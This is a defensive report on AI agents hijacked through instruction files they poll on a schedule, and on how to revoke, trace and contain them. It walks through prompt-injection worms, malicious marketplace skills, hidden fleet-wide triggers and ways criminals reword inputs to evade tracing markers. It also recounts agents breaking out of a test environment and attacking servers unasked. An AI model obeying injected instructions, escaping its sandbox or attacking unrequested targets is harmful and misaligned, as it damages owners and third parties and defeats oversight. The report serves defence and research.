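Defenders could send a stop instruction to free the last two groups, a total of 1,500 agents, but the other 8,500 would receive it too. The instruction would free 750 agents if half of the 1,500 obeyed and removed everything the attacker had added. If 2% of the 8,500 misread it and deleted legitimate tasks, 170 owners would suffer damage that an empty file would not have caused. And if the attacker had told the 1,500 to stop checking the original domain, the instruction would free none of them and still harm the 170 owners. Any agents still hijacked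 would keep running until someone cleaned their files or cancelled the keys and accounts they use.

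## Revoking keys, accounts and skills

A camera in the Mirai botnet needed only electricity and an internet connection. An agent also needs a language model to work out each step, access tokens for its owner's services and, often, skills from a marketplace. Whoever issues these can withdraw them, wherever the agent gets its instructions. Revocation can therefore reach hijacked agents that keep running after defenders seize the instruction source.

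### Five ways to cut an agent off

| What is cancelled | Who can do it | How fast it works | What survives | Innocent people affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model key or account | AI company or owner | Usually by the next model call | Installed programs, and agents with a second model | The victim and anyone sharing the account |
| Platform token, such as a Moltbook login | The platform | Usually by the next request | Access to public pages and other services | The agent's owner |
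| Delegated access to email, files or payments | The service or owner | Seconds, or until the token expires | Queued work and tokens derived from the first | Anyone relying on the same permission |
| Skill in a marketplace | The marketplace | At once for new installations | Installed copies and the changes they made | Users of the publisher's harmless skills |
| The agent's timers and process | The owner or administrator | At once for new runs | Actions under way and tasks outside the agent | The owner, who loses a working assistant |

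### Model keys and accounts

Cancelling the model key is the most effective revocation, because an agent can't interpret new orders without a model. If an AI company disables a key at 12:10, an agent that wakes at 12:30 gets an error message. But the hostile entry is still in its checklist, so the agent will start obeying again if the owner installs a new key without removing the entry. The company needs to tell the owner why it cancelled the old key.

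A company can also close the account, which stops every agent and product that uses it. OpenAI disabled the key and the account that the SesameOp malware used as a mailbox. Cancelling one key is the better first step when an assistant has been hijacked, because the account belongs to the victim, who may also run a business on it.

Neither measure removes conventional malware that a hijacked agent has already installed, such as Sliver in Zenity Labs' demonstration.

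### Platform tokens and delegated access

Moltbook can cancel an agent's login token, which stops the agent from posting, voting and reading private messages. The agent could still download heartbeat.md, because it is a public file. Only OpenAI or the keys' owners can cancel the OpenAI keys that Wiz found in private messages on the site.

Owners often connect agents to email or calendars through OAuth, a standard for giving an app a token with limited permissions instead of the owner's password. The service can later cancel the token. In a large system, though, several gateways may hold copies of the permission, and the change has to reach each of them.

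Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested what happens when a revocation notice doesn't reach some gateways. They set up eight gateways that controlled access to files and a database, and two servers that each passed revocation notices to four of the gateways. Both servers confirmed and stored a notice, but the researchers blocked one server from passing it on. Of the 225 calls in total, 112 were assigned to that server's four gateways, which let all of them through. The result was the same in all 30 rounds and in a second set of 30 on separate machines.

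The researchers cut off half the gateways, so the 50% failure rate doesn't measure how often revocation fails in practice. But the test shows that a confirmation of receipt doesn't prove access has ended. In another test, an agent chose its own next step after each result. When every gateway had applied the revocation, they refused all 31 of the agent's later calls. When the notice was stored but not applied, the agent made 344 more calls, 145 of which changed something.

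Short-lived tokens avoid some of this. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes two options. A service can check each token with a central server, which slows every transaction, or the issuer can make tokens expire after about five minutes and refuse to renew them. With expiring tokens, an attacker keeps access for at most five minutes after a revocation, and two and a half on average. But an agent that wakes every half hour needs a longer-lasting credential to obtain new tokens, and defenders have to cancel that credential too. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that frequent reissuing works poorly for long-running agents.

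Work that an agent has already handed to another system can also outlast its token. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reserves something with a provider and queues a job. The controller then cancels the task, revokes the token and sees the agent's process exit, but a remote worker can still pick up the job and complete the reservation. Timers, cron entries and tokens created from the revoked one can also survive. Two common standards, MCP for connecting agents to tools and A2A for connecting agents to each other, let a controller request cancellation but don't guarantee that the work stops.

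Zhu and Wang propose blocking a scheduled action at the last point where a provider can still refuse it. In their tests, the action still went through after cancellation alone, and also when they only stopped new permissions from being issued. It failed once the provider installed its own block. This remedy requires every provider that might hold leftover work to take part.

Revocation can also stop legitimate work when an agent serves more than one party. If a purchasing agent acts for two departments and an attacker hijacks the first department's permission, cancelling the agent's whole credential would also stop the second department's orders. *VERA* (2026) describes a prototype that cancels only the withdrawn permission and leaves the agent active if it has another valid one. If both departments withdraw permission at once, the system must stop the agent, even though neither withdrawal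 alone would stop it.

### Skills removed from the marketplace

ClawHub has revoked skills repeatedly in 2026. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, reports that the marketplace removed the skills from the early malicious campaigns or marked them as malicious, and began screening new ones with VirusTotal. Fadilpašić reports that when Unit 42 later found five more malicious skills, OpenClaw removed them and banned the accounts behind them.

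Banning a few publishers can address many malicious skills. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that investigators traced the ClawHavoc campaign's malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677 of them. But a new publisher needed only an account more than a week old, with no proof of identity, so an attacker could keep spare accounts ready and easily replace a banned one.

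Removing a skill from the marketplace also doesn't delete it from machines that already have it. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub skills use external websites to hide in plain sight* found that skills deleted from ClawHub remained in its official backup on GitHub, which many people copy for their own use.

Even an owner who deletes the local copy of a skill may not be safe. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examines 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, of which 607 asked the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite first. Deleting one of those skills does not remove whatever the prerequisite installed. Another skill, project-init, changed the agent's start-up routine so that, after a single use, every later session fetched and ran the attacker's code. This was in effect a fetch-and-follow loop, and deleting the skill did not remove it.

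### The owner's off switch

An owner can turn off an agent without waiting for a company to act. Most agent frameworks have controls for pausing, cancelling or timing out a run. However, *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) found that none of six widely used frameworks reliably stopped every action. The six were two versions of LangGraph, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI, and did not include OpenClaw.

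Five of the frameworks can pause for a person's approval before an action, but in all five, another action planned for the same step could go ahead during the pause. An owner could reject an action and find it had already happened. Some tools also finished their work after the framework had reported a run as cancelled or timed out. When Khan drove the frameworks with real models, actions went ahead when they should not have in 215 of 1,200 runs. The models rarely planned actions together in one step during ordinary customer-service tasks, but injected text could make them do so every time.

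Khan's fix is a separate program, SoundGate, that must approve each action before it takes effect. It blocked all the failures Khan had measured, as long as every action went through it. NVIDIA also puts its controls outside the agent. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), restarting a sandbox in NVIDIA's OpenShell invalidates the agent's old credentials, and NVIDIA claims that its Sentry hardware can quarantine an escaping agent within milliseconds.

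An owner without such tools should disconnect the machine from the network and cancel the agent's keys from another device. A stop request typed into the chat works only if the hijacked agent carries it out.

### Finding the account behind an agent

A website under attack can see an agent's requests, and the AI company can see which account is paying for the model, but neither can easily connect the two. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into servers of the AI company Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected the attack and OpenAI separately noticed strange activity in its test, but nobody knew the two were connected until the investigators made contact.

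*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to make that link. An authorised investigator, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, plants a marker in something the agent will read. The agent passes the text to its model, so the marker ends up in the AI company's logs. The investigator tells the company what the marker was and roughly when the agent read it. The company searches the sessions active at that time and finds the matching account, without showing the investigator anyone else's conversations.

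If the agent accepts messages or polls a service the investigator controls, the investigator can put the marker in a reply. Otherwise the investigator has to guess where the agent will go next and leave markers there. Chocron and colleagues list a polling loop among the easiest cases because the agent keeps returning to the same place. A wrong guess produces no match, but it doesn't implicate anyone else.

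The simplest marker is a unique string, such as a made-up reference number. In tests where nobody tried to evade the search, the researchers recovered every code they planted in conversations and in responses from websites built for hacking exercises. Markers on web pages sometimes disappeared when software stripped or summarised the page before the model saw it, though visible text survived better than hidden labels. Searching for a code also takes little computation, since the time grows in proportion to the number of sessions.

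Criminals who run their own agents can defeat exact codes by rewording everything the agents read. For these cases, Chocron and colleagues use properties of the content, such as a caller's mood or a page's layout and purpose. The investigator secretly picks several properties from a long list and builds them into the content. The AI company runs a trained classifier on each session and reports a match if the classifier finds enough of them.

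Suppose the investigator picks five properties from a list of 30, and three are enough for a match. A criminal who knows the list but not the selection could remove 15 of the 30 from everything the agent reads. This would defeat the search half the time, assuming the removal and the classifier both worked perfectly. To be certain of defeating it, the criminal would have to remove 28, which would also remove much of the information the agent needs for its task.

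The table gives the results with five properties. Targeted rewriting means that the attacker knew the list and rewrote any property on it.

| Setting | Needed for a match | Found, no evasion | Found after rewording | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
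| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Rewording did little damage to the markers except in conversations, where targeted rewriting hid most of them. Web pages repeat their purpose in headings, menus and body text, so a criminal has more to remove. Criminals can also discard any input that contains too many of the listed properties. In separate tests with longer selections, this discarded 84% of ordinary conversations and over 40% of ordinary web pages and hacking sessions.

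The false matches are a bigger problem for innocent users. If 10,000 conversations were active during the search, a false-match rate of 1.5% would produce 150 wrong matches. A stricter test, requiring six of nine properties, would reduce them to about 20 but find only 79% of marked conversations. The company should therefore have people review the matches before it closes any accounts.

Investigators can test a polling agent again at its next heartbeat. If they planted a different selection then and required both to match, the 150 false matches would fall to about two, and investigators would still find 93% of marked agents. The gain would be smaller if the two results weren't independent.

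Hijacked assistants should be easier to trace than criminals' own agents, because their owners aren't filtering what the assistants read. Defenders who seized an instruction source could replace the file's contents with a harmless reference number. Each AI company could then search for that number to find all its customers' agents that had fetched the file. Chocron and colleagues traced sessions one at a time and didn't test this. The search would also return agents that had refused the earlier hostile order, so the company would have to check what each one had done before suspending its key. It would identify the victim who owns the agent, not the person who hijacked it.

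The method does not cover models that people run on their own hardware. It also depends on AI companies keeping logs and agreeing to search them. The researchers simulated those logs, generated the conversations with a small model and used another small model as the hacking agent. They measured false matches on only 150 hacking sessions. In two of the three settings, marked examples were longer than unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect. AI companies would need to repeat the tests on real traffic before relying on the figures.

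### Amodei's warning and the "leash"

The Hugging Face incident also set off a public argument about botnets. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, described the agents involved as a "fanatically devoted collective" that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within six to 12 months a more capable but similarly misaligned swarm could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", and that the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. The essay does not explain technically how this would happen. Amodei uses the scenario to argue that AI companies should improve their models more slowly.

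In *The agents that could take over the internet — or not* (Sabin, 2026), Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, pointed out that a conventional botnet costs little to run once it has hijacked its devices, whereas a swarm of agents needs models and computing power. Companies that sell access to models can watch for abuse and cut it off. Attackers who use open models avoid that control but have to pay for computing. Lee said that either way, this is a clear restraint that defenders have never had on a botnet.

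Greg Notch of the security company Expel called the idea of a malicious swarm "far-fetched". Numa Dhamani of iVerify thought taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible because it has so many different networks and technologies. Sabin adds that the OpenAI agents were in a hacking test with their safety classifiers turned off. The computer scientist Vishal Misra blames very lax security around the test and says the agents did what they had been trained to do (Ortutay, 2026, *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*).

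Others argued that attackers wouldn't need to take over the whole internet. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that a swarm could already cause billions in damage by compromising a few widely used software suppliers. Ortutay illustrates this dependence on suppliers with one security firm's faulty update, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals in 2024. The critics' case against a takeover of the entire internet is persuasive, but it doesn't rule out serious damage through a few suppliers.

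Lee's leash existed in the Hugging Face incident. The agents ran on OpenAI's models, so OpenAI could have cut them off at any time, but first it had to notice what they were doing. Cutting off an agent is possible only if someone is watching it and knows whose it is.

Open models weaken revocation further. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence told Axios that several attackers had switched to open models after running into Claude's safeguards. If attackers rent those models from a hosting company, that company can still close their account. If they run the models themselves, there is no key to cancel, although a data centre could still shut down machines they rent. They can also reduce the cost of running models by using someone else's hardware, such as the unprotected AI services that the agent in Symantec's case was looking for.

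Criminals already collect model keys, as in the ClawHavoc and Carbonato cases. When an attacker uses a stolen key, somebody else pays, but the key's owner or the AI company can still cancel it. Even so, an attacker with 100 keys who uses one at a time, and loses each after a day, could keep going for more than three months.

An attacker who hijacks a fetch-and-follow loop doesn't need to steal a key, because each victim's agent already has a paid model account. The attacker gets the computing free, as with a conventional botnet. Lee's point about cost therefore fails for this kind of attack, though a victim's spending limit might cap the activity. Lee's point about control still holds, but revoking access shuts off the victim's assistant as well as the attacker's bot.

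### How much of a fleet revocation could stop

Suppose 70% of a hijacked fleet uses AI companies that cooperate with investigators, and those companies identify 80% of the hijacked agents among their customers. They can cut off 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of the fleet. Some agents may come back with another key or model, so the full estimate is:

share stopped = p × q × (1 − r)

Here p is the share of agents using cooperating companies, q is the share of those that the companies identify, and r is the share of cut-off agents that return.

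| Situation | p | q | r | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 70% | 80% | 0 | 56% |
| Companies identify every agent | 70% | 100% | 0 | 70% |
| Every company cooperates | 100% | 80% | 0 | 80% |
| A quarter of cut-off agents return | 70% | 80% | 25% | 42% |
| Most agents use models outside the companies' control | 20% | 80% | 0 | 16% |

Cooperation matters more than detection in this example. Raising p by ten percentage points stops another 8% of the fleet, while the same increase in q stops another 7%. That difference is small, but p also limits how much of the fleet can be stopped, however good detection becomes. Criminals who run their own agents can lower p by moving to models on their own hardware. For a hijacked fleet that reads one public file, markers might bring q close to 100%, but cooperation would still be the main limit. Stopping 90% of a fleet would require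 p and q to both be about 95%, even if no agents returned.

Revocation looks better as a second step, after seizing the instruction source. The hypothetical seizure left 1,500 of 10,000 agents hijacked. If those 1,500 used the same mix of models as the full 10,000, revocation at the starting rate would stop 840 of them and leave 660. The owners of the 840 would lose their assistants until they had cleaned them and installed new keys.

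There appears to be no public record of an AI company doing this to a fleet of hijacked assistants in 2026. The bans on ClawHub show that a marketplace can act against publishers, but not whether several AI companies could coordinate. Members of Congress Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which thezvi discusses in *AI #179 Part 2*. Lieu presented it as a response to advanced models that escape their guardrails or have too few, which is a different problem from ordinary assistants following instructions from a hijacked file.

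### Agent identities and revocation lists

Several proposals would give each agent a verifiable identity, so that a service could check for revocation before letting the agent act. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording an agent as registered, active, suspended or retired. A suspended agent keeps its record, which helps investigators and lets the owner restore the agent after a clean-up. *OpenAgenet* (2026) addresses the delay before a status change reaches every service. Services may store an agent's status for a while, so each check should show where the status came from and when it was last confirmed. If that information is too old, the service must either risk admitting a revoked agent or turn away legitimate ones.

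*Law at the Speed of AI* adds a contractual form of revocation, in which withdrawing an agent's legal authority would also invalidate the credentials of any agents it had delegated work to. Services would still have to check those credentials.

Most of these revocation systems are not in general use. OAuth revocation is an established standard. Keycloak, an open-source login server, has an experimental feature for sending revocation notices to other systems, which Liu, Yu and Zhang used in their tests. SkillFab, a skill registry described by Xu, Cai and colleagues (2026), is running and lets users revoke the tokens their agents use to publish. VERA is a prototype, and *OpenAgenet* is a design for a wider network.

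The largest gap is the lack of a credential issuer that most services would trust. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* compares the problem to website encryption, which became nearly universal after Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates automatically. Agents have no equivalent, and no organisation has taken on creating one. Without an issuer in contact with every service, there is also no reliable way to tell services that a credential is no longer valid.

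An identity system would help investigators find an agent's owner without planting markers. It could also cover agents that run their own models, if services refused agents without credentials. But it wouldn't detect a hijacking, because an agent that has started following an attacker's file still presents its owner's valid credential. Services will accept the agent until someone reports it and the issuer suspends the credential.

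## Building loops that are harder to redirect

Takedowns and revocation begin only after somebody notices an attack, but publishers, owners and developers can make the loop safer beforehand. They can check the instructions when the agent fetches them, limit how the model treats the text, restrict what the agent can do, and make it fetch less often. Most of these safeguards remove some of the convenience that made the loop attractive.

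### Signed instructions

The simplest safeguard is to pin the instruction file to one version. The owner reads the file once, and the harness stores its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. If a later download has a different hash, the harness withholds the text from the model until the owner approves it. This works against an intruder, the buyer of a lapsed domain and a publisher who turns hostile. It also delays every legitimate update, and an owner who gets a request every few days may start approving updates without reading them.

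A digital signature check accepts the publisher's updates, but it also accepts hostile updates signed with the publisher's stolen key. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) presents The Update Framework (TUF), which divides signing among four roles to withstand the theft of some keys.

| Role | What it signs | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
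| Root | The list of keys each role may use | Continued use of a stolen key after the publisher replaces it |
| Targets | The hash and length of each file | Altered files |
| Snapshot, originally called release | The versions of the signed lists that belong together | Mixtures of old and new files |
| Timestamp | The latest snapshot, with a short expiry date | A server that hides new versions |

If Moltbook used TUF, the harness would first download the timestamp file and check its signature, its expiry date, and that its version was no older than the last one seen. It would then check the snapshot, the targets list and the hash of heartbeat.md, in that order. The model would receive the text only if every check passed. Ordinary code does the checking, so an attacker can't persuade the agent to skip it.

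A role can also require signatures from several people. Suppose a thief has a 5% chance of stealing any one key. If the publisher requires two of three keys and the thefts are independent, the chance of stealing enough falls to 0.7%. Three keys on the same laptop would offer little extra protection because they could be stolen together.

Expiry dates would help with abandoned sources. Someone who bought a lapsed domain couldn't sign a new timestamp, so the loops would stop once the last timestamp expired. But a publisher who forgot to renew the timestamp would also stop everyone's agents. Keeping several keys safe is a lot of work for a hobbyist who publishes one text file, but reasonable for a company whose file directs thousands of agents.

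### What a signature cannot stop

A signature proves that someone with the right keys approved the text, but that person may not have read it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) describes how an attacker got a destructive instruction into an official release of Amazon Q Developer, a programming assistant, in July 2025. The attacker used a token with excessive permissions to add the text to the source code, and Amazon's build system automatically included it in version 1.84.0. The instruction was to delete local files and cloud resources, but a syntax error prevented it from running.

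A build system that signs whatever it builds will also sign hostile text. Requiring several people to sign would help only if they read the changes first. Signatures also offer no protection when a publisher sells the project, because the buyer gets the signing keys.

Signed instructions can also lead the agent to unsigned text. An agent using TUF could verify that Meta had approved Moltbook's heartbeat file, but strangers would still write the posts the agent then fetches. Signing each post would show which account wrote it but would not make the content safer.

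### Treating fetched text as data

An owner can avoid remote instructions by keeping the procedure in a local file and fetching only data. For example, the harness might accept only the number of unread messages and a list of post titles. A post title could still contain an injection, but the publisher could no longer rewrite the whole task. However, new features would reach the agent only when the owner updated the local file.

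Most agents read free text. OpenClaw labels this text as untrusted if it comes from outside. According to OpenClaw's *Prompt injection*, the harness also removes strings that some self-hosted models could mistake for the start of a new speaker's turn. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks*, group such labels with filters and structured prompts. They note that agents feed tool output back to the model throughout a long task, so hostile text can enter at many points.

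These defences often fail when the attacker can adapt to them. Matsuoka cites a study in which adaptive attacks beat most of the 12 defences tested more than 90% of the time, although many were originally reported to stop almost all attacks. In a fetch-and-follow loop, the label also contradicts the owner's order to follow the text.

A stronger approach is to use code to separate the plan from the data. CaMeL, another system Matsuoka discusses, takes the plan from trusted input and limits where untrusted data can go. It completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a test set for agents, while keeping its security guarantee. Some of the other tasks might have failed without CaMeL too, but an owner should expect an agent to get less done with it.

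### Stopping stored text from returning

In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) built a worm and a defence against it. The worm spreads through stored text that the agent's harness loads later. They tested it on three agent frameworks, unnamed because the developers were still fixing the flaws. On each framework, a single message started a chain of three infected agents without further human action, and another chain crossed between frameworks in the same way. The two models tested, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, followed the worm's instructions every time, but both are old and small by current standards.

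Zha and Wang found 31 kinds of stored text that could carry the worm. The harness loaded 26 of them as user messages, and models followed instructions there more often than in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. The paper gives no exact rates. Heartbeat checklists were among the riskier kinds because the harness loads them as user messages on a schedule.

The RTW-A defence is based on the order of events. Saved hostile text becomes dangerous only when the harness later shows it to a model that can still take high-risk actions, such as running commands, sending messages or changing stored instructions. RTW-A labels text from outside, and anything the agent writes after reading it, as tainted. It then applies a different rule to each kind of text.

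| Text | Rule | Convenience lost |
|---|---|---|
| Files that define the agent's identity and policy | The agent cannot change them while running | It cannot adjust its own standing rules |
| Ordinary files with tainted text | A model with high-risk powers cannot read them | It cannot freely reuse notes from the web |
| Long-term memory | Only short-lived, low-authority entries in a fixed format become trusted | It cannot save free-form instructions for later |
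| Web pages, emails and messages | The model can read them, but high-risk actions are then blocked or need approval | It cannot read something and act on it unattended |

Conventional programs can still check or compile a tainted file, as long as they return only limited results such as an error code. The model cannot clear a taint label itself. Clearing one requires an outside check, such as a verified signature or a person's approval.

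Zha and Wang prove that hostile text cannot complete the sequence of being saved, reloaded and acted on. They assume that the harness controls every relevant read and action, that labels persist across restarts, and that the system starts clean. A program running outside the harness could break the first assumption, as the Windows task in Zenity Labs' demonstration would. They also treat high-risk actions as blocked after an outside read, but the design lets a person approve them, so a careless approval would let the attack continue.

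The researchers tested RTW-A on one of the three frameworks. It blocked all the attacks they had demonstrated, and they report that normal work continued. But they don't say how many trials they ran, how many legitimate tasks failed or how much the checks slowed the agent. The test shows that the design can work, but not how annoying it would be in daily use.

This restriction would probably be very annoying for the owner of a Moltbook agent. Reading a post would taint the session, and replying would count as a high-risk action because it sends a message to an outside system. The agent could read the forum overnight, but its owner would have to approve each comment in the morning. A signature could keep the heartbeat file from tainting the session, but strangers' posts would still taint it. The restriction would interfere much less with an agent that only reads pages and saves a summary.

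### Limiting what the agent can do

Isolating an agent in a sandbox limits the damage if the model obeys a hostile order. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* describes its sandbox as "not a perfect security boundary". The sandbox stopped AgentWorm, but Zhang and colleagues found no configuration that used it. If an instruction source is hijacked, the sandbox's value depends on what the owner puts inside it. An agent whose sandbox contains the owner's email password can still send email.

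The owner can also limit where the agent connects. NemoClaw, NVIDIA's security layer for OpenClaw, blocks unlisted destinations until the operator approves them. According to NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026), the default list of allowed destinations includes GitHub, ClawHub and Telegram. Attackers have used all three. ZombAI fetched orders from GitHub, criminals distributed malicious skills through ClawHub, and Carbonato's operators send commands over Telegram. An owner who doesn't need these services should remove them from the list.

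Giving agents narrow credentials is less inconvenient for owners. An agent that posts on Moltbook needs its Moltbook token, but not access to the owner's bank or work files. Matsuoka recommends that no single run of an agent have both unrestricted access to secrets and an unrestricted way to send data out. Owners would have to set up separate agents for separate jobs, which takes time once but doesn't interrupt them every day.

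OpenClaw recommends using a reader agent without powerful tools to summarise outside text and pass the summary to the main agent. But a summary can still carry a hostile instruction, and Zha and Wang made their worm's text more likely to survive summarising. Agents in the same OpenClaw installation can also message each other by default, so the owner has to restrict that channel too.

Permission limits have to block both the worm's spread and its persistence. In Zha and Wang's tests, turning off messaging stopped the worm from spreading but left it on the infected machine. Turning off file writing kept it from persisting but still let it spread. Turning off both stopped the worm from doing either, but also prevented the agent from doing its ordinary work.

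Owner approval is most useful for rare changes with lasting effects, such as a new scheduled job, an edit to the standing instructions or a new destination. Suppose an agent runs five commands at each of 48 daily heartbeats. Approving every command would mean 240 requests a day, which no owner would read carefully. Approving only edits to the standing instructions might mean two requests a week. Changes proposed overnight could wait until morning.

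The harness also has to stop other programs from making these changes. Matsuoka describes Mini Shai-Hulud, malware found in about 323 packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code, in May 2026. It added startup entries to the settings of Claude Code and a popular code editor, so it ran again in later sessions. An approval rule inside the agent would not have stopped it, because the malware edited the files directly. It would be a better defence to keep the settings under a separate user account so that ordinary programs cannot change them.

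### Slower timers and stronger models

By the earlier calculation, an attacker who alters a file takes eight times as long to reach agents that fetch it every four hours as those that fetch it every half hour. A forum agent loses little by replying a few hours late, but an agent that watches a failing server may need to check every few minutes, so its owner should rely more on the other safeguards.

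Staggering the timers keeps agents from all fetching a change at once. OpenClaw, for example, delays jobs scheduled for the top of the hour by up to five minutes. This eases the load on servers but gives defenders almost no extra time to respond.

Staged release would give defenders much more time. Each harness could wait for a random period of up to 48 hours after first seeing a new version before passing it to the model. If defenders replaced a hostile file as quickly as Moltbook closed its database hole, only about 5% of the fleet would have used it by then. Without the delay, a half-hour timer would have exposed every agent. The harness has to enforce the wait itself, because an intruder on the publisher's server could skip any stages the server controlled.

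Urgent fixes would also wait up to two days, though a signed pause message could stop the loop in the meantime. Staged release wouldn't suit forum posts, which agents need to read while the discussion is going on.

Running scheduled checks on a cheaper model makes the loop easier to redirect when nobody is watching. OpenClaw advises against small or old models for agents with tools. It cites a 2026 contest with 272,000 attacks, where an attack succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and hid it from the user. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, 1.3% against the smaller Haiku 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have replaced these, and OpenClaw warns that attackers who adapt have beaten leading defences more than 80% of the time.

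Rehberger's alternative is to run heartbeats less often, and the savings can pay for a better model. If the better model costs five times as much per check, running it every two and a half hours costs the same as running the cheaper one every half hour. The longer interval also slows an attacker down.

### What the frameworks turn on by default

OpenClaw has recently made its timer safer. According to OpenClaw's *Configuration*, heartbeats are now ordinary automation jobs, and the periodic check is switched off in new installations, so the 30-minute default applies to earlier versions. The upgrade tool preserves existing schedules, so agents that were already polling may continue.

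When the current version of OpenClaw runs a job, it uses notes stored with the job instead of reading HEARTBEAT.md. A Moltbook entry in the old file would presumably keep working only if someone, or the upgrade tool, had copied it into a job. An agent with the automation tool can still start a new loop by creating a job for itself.

OpenClaw's *Security* describes the defaults as "conservative", which is fair for incoming connections, but they are much looser about what the agent can do once it is running. On an ordinary computer, the gateway accepts only local connections, and most chat channels answer strangers with a pairing code instead of passing their messages to the agent.

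| Product | Setting | Default |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Periodic check on a new installation | Off |
| OpenClaw | Sandbox | Off |
| OpenClaw | Approval for commands on the owner's machine | Off |
| OpenClaw | Untrusted labels on fetched text | On |
| OpenClaw | Messages between agents in one installation | Allowed between every pair |
| Claude Code | If the sandbox cannot start | Show a warning and run without it |
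| Hermes | Context for a heartbeat | The existing conversation |
| Hermes | Context for a cron job | A fresh session |
| NemoClaw | Limits on destinations | On, with a list of approved services |

OpenClaw says it intentionally lets an assistant with one trusted owner run commands without approval. It also publishes a stricter configuration that blocks commands, file tools and automation tools. An owner who copies it gets a much safer chat assistant, but one that can't do most of the errands people use OpenClaw for.

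If the sandbox is unavailable, Claude Code by default shows a warning and keeps running. This is a particular problem for unattended work, because nobody may see the warning. Anthropic offers a setting that makes Claude Code stop instead, and anyone who schedules it should turn this on. According to Anthropic, the sandbox applies to commands but not to built-in tools such as the one that fetches web pages. Separate permission rules control those tools, so an owner who wants to restrict a fetch-and-follow loop has to configure both the sandbox and the permission rules.

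### How a whole fleet can fail together

Safeguards on one agent may leave a fleet exposed. Matsuoka calls the worst case "Order 66", after the command in *Star Wars* that turns an army against its own leaders. In the AI version, many agents carry a hidden rule that does nothing until a later message triggers it, when they all delete whatever they can reach. Matsuoka found no public record of the complete attack up to 5 August 2026, though researchers or criminals have carried out its separate parts.

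The attack can reach a fleet by three routes. An attacker can hide the rule in a model or skill before people install it, or plant it later, for example in memory that many agents share, and then send the trigger. One infected agent can also pass the attack to others, as happened with AgentWorm.

All three routes need six conditions. The rule must be present, survive until needed and receive its trigger. The agent must have authority to act and access to something valuable. The owners must fail to contain the damage or recover from it. Removing any one of them stops the large-scale disaster on every route, though some agents may already have done damage.

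Defenders who cannot guarantee any of those six have to block the routes themselves. Matsuoka works out the two smallest combinations that close all three:

- Block both the broadcast of triggers and the spread from agent to agent.
- Block compromised releases, the planting of rules after installation, and the spread from agent to agent.

Scanning skills before installation would therefore leave two routes open. Isolating agents from one another would also leave two open, since an attacker could still use a poisoned release or shared memory.

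An attacker who hijacks a heartbeat file could plant a hidden rule one day and trigger it the next, or give an immediate order, which leaves no hidden rule for a scanner to find. Restricting the agent's authority would limit the damage in either case. Backups that the agent cannot change would cause little inconvenience and let owners recover deleted files, but they wouldn't help with stolen passwords.

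Matsuoka also shows why defenders should consider the whole fleet when estimating how fast a worm will spread. The spread factor is the ratio of new infections in one round to those in the previous round, once the pattern settles. The infection grows if this factor is above one and dies out if it is below one.

The example has two groups of agents. Networked agents can write messages and shared files, while more isolated agents use some of what the networked ones produce. The table gives the average number of new infections that one infected agent causes before someone cleans it.

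| Infection passes from | To | Without controls | With controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networked | Networked | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Networked | Isolated | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Isolated | Networked | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Isolated | Isolated | 0.45 | 0.12 |

The two groups infect each other, and their combined spread factor is 1.092, so new infections grow by about 9% a round. An administrator who checked the groups separately might think both were safe, because within each group one infected agent causes, on average, fewer than one new infection. With controls, the combined factor falls to 0.381.

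Starting with 100 infected networked agents, the figures give the following numbers of new infections.

| Round | Without controls | With controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 115 | 43 |
| 2 | 126 | 17 |
| 3 | 138 | 6 |

The improvement comes from the combined effect of isolating messages, quarantining imported material, preventing changes to stored instructions, and removing infections faster. All the infection rates are invented, so they can't be used to estimate how much isolation alone would achieve on a real fleet. But the example does suggest that defenders may not need to eliminate every infection. Here, reducing the rate at which networked agents infect isolated ones from 0.40 to below 0.25 would bring the spread factor below one, even if nothing else changed.

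The spread factor covers only infections that pass between agents. If 1,000 networked agents obeyed a hijacked instruction file, the controls in the example would limit further spread to about 700 more agents, but they would not protect the first 1,000. Protecting those agents would require checking the file and limiting what each agent can do after reading it.
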